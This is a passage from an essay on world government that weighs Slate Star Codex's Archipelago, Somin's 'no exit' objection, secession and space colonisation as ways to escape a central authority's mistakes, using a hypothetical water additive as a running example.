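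He ends the post on rot by asking whether it would be enough to keep global governance very simple and modular, with few dependencies between its parts. If each province had its own courts, farms and laboratories, a failure in one would be less likely to disable the others. The centre could also repair one of its own rules without disturbing the others.

Archipelago shows how hard it would be to keep the centre simple. Slate Star Codex Abridged begins with a ban on war, then adds rules about pollution, media and child-rearing, and even proposes extra taxes for people who use a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them. Each addition solves a real problem but may also interact with all the others. Four rules form six pairs that could interact, and forty form 780. Every new rule also gives the centre another possible reason to intervene.

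One reader suggested to Hanson that a successful world government would respond to planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to its parts. That list of central powers is about as short as it could be, but the power to guarantee human rights could still be used to override local decisions. Officials who wanted to treat a province's water, for example, would surely say they were protecting its children's human rights.

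### A government nobody can leave

Nozick and Alexander both rely on people's freedom to move, but moving changes only the rules that differ between communities, and everyone remains under the central authority. Bader notes that any common framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer another one.

Somin treats this as a basic objection to world government, which he describes on The Volokh Conspiracy as "a regime with no exit". In the Cato Institute essay, he argues that people choose where to live more carefully than they vote, because moving determines which government they live under, while a single vote almost never decides an election. Under a world government, they could still choose between provinces but not between central authorities. Voters would also have to judge policies for the whole planet, when many know little about their own country's policies.

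Somin concedes that a world government might give people more choice among local governments by removing barriers to migration. Someone who can't get permission to enter any better country could gain more freedom from this than they would lose by giving up a theoretical right to leave the world state. But he doubts that it would happen, since many governments restrict movement within their own borders, and he thinks international agreements could widen migration without the same risk.

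The risk he has in mind grows with time. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. The chance that it does so within a century is 63 per cent, not the 37 per cent he gives, which is the chance that it remains a democracy throughout. A dictatorship that controlled every nuclear weapon could also threaten to destroy a rebellious city without fearing retaliation from abroad.

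A right for whole communities to secede would provide a more complete exit than a right for individuals to move. In a LessWrong discussion of *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, one commenter treats Archipelago as a direction for reform, with the secession of California or Texas as a step toward it. If the untreated province seceded, the centre's laws would no longer apply to its water. But a community that wanted to build a forbidden weapon could secede too, and a centre that believed children were dying would have a strong motive to refuse permission.

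Physical distance could protect a community even if the centre withdrew its consent. On Earth, police can reach almost any province within a day or so. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach it. If the untreated province were a colony orbiting that star, and the centre sent troops in the tenth year, the infertility would appear on Earth when they were about halfway there, and a radio message could still overtake the ships and recall them.

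Even distant colonists could hear about the additive's early success and adopt it. The centre might also send armed machines with the first settlers or, as Hanson fears on Overcoming Bias, forbid space colonisation. Officials who considered untreated water monstrous would have a special reason to stop parents from taking children where nobody could rescue them. If the officials still let the colonists travel beyond their reach, the colony would be safe from the centre's later mistakes but would no longer be part of the singleton.
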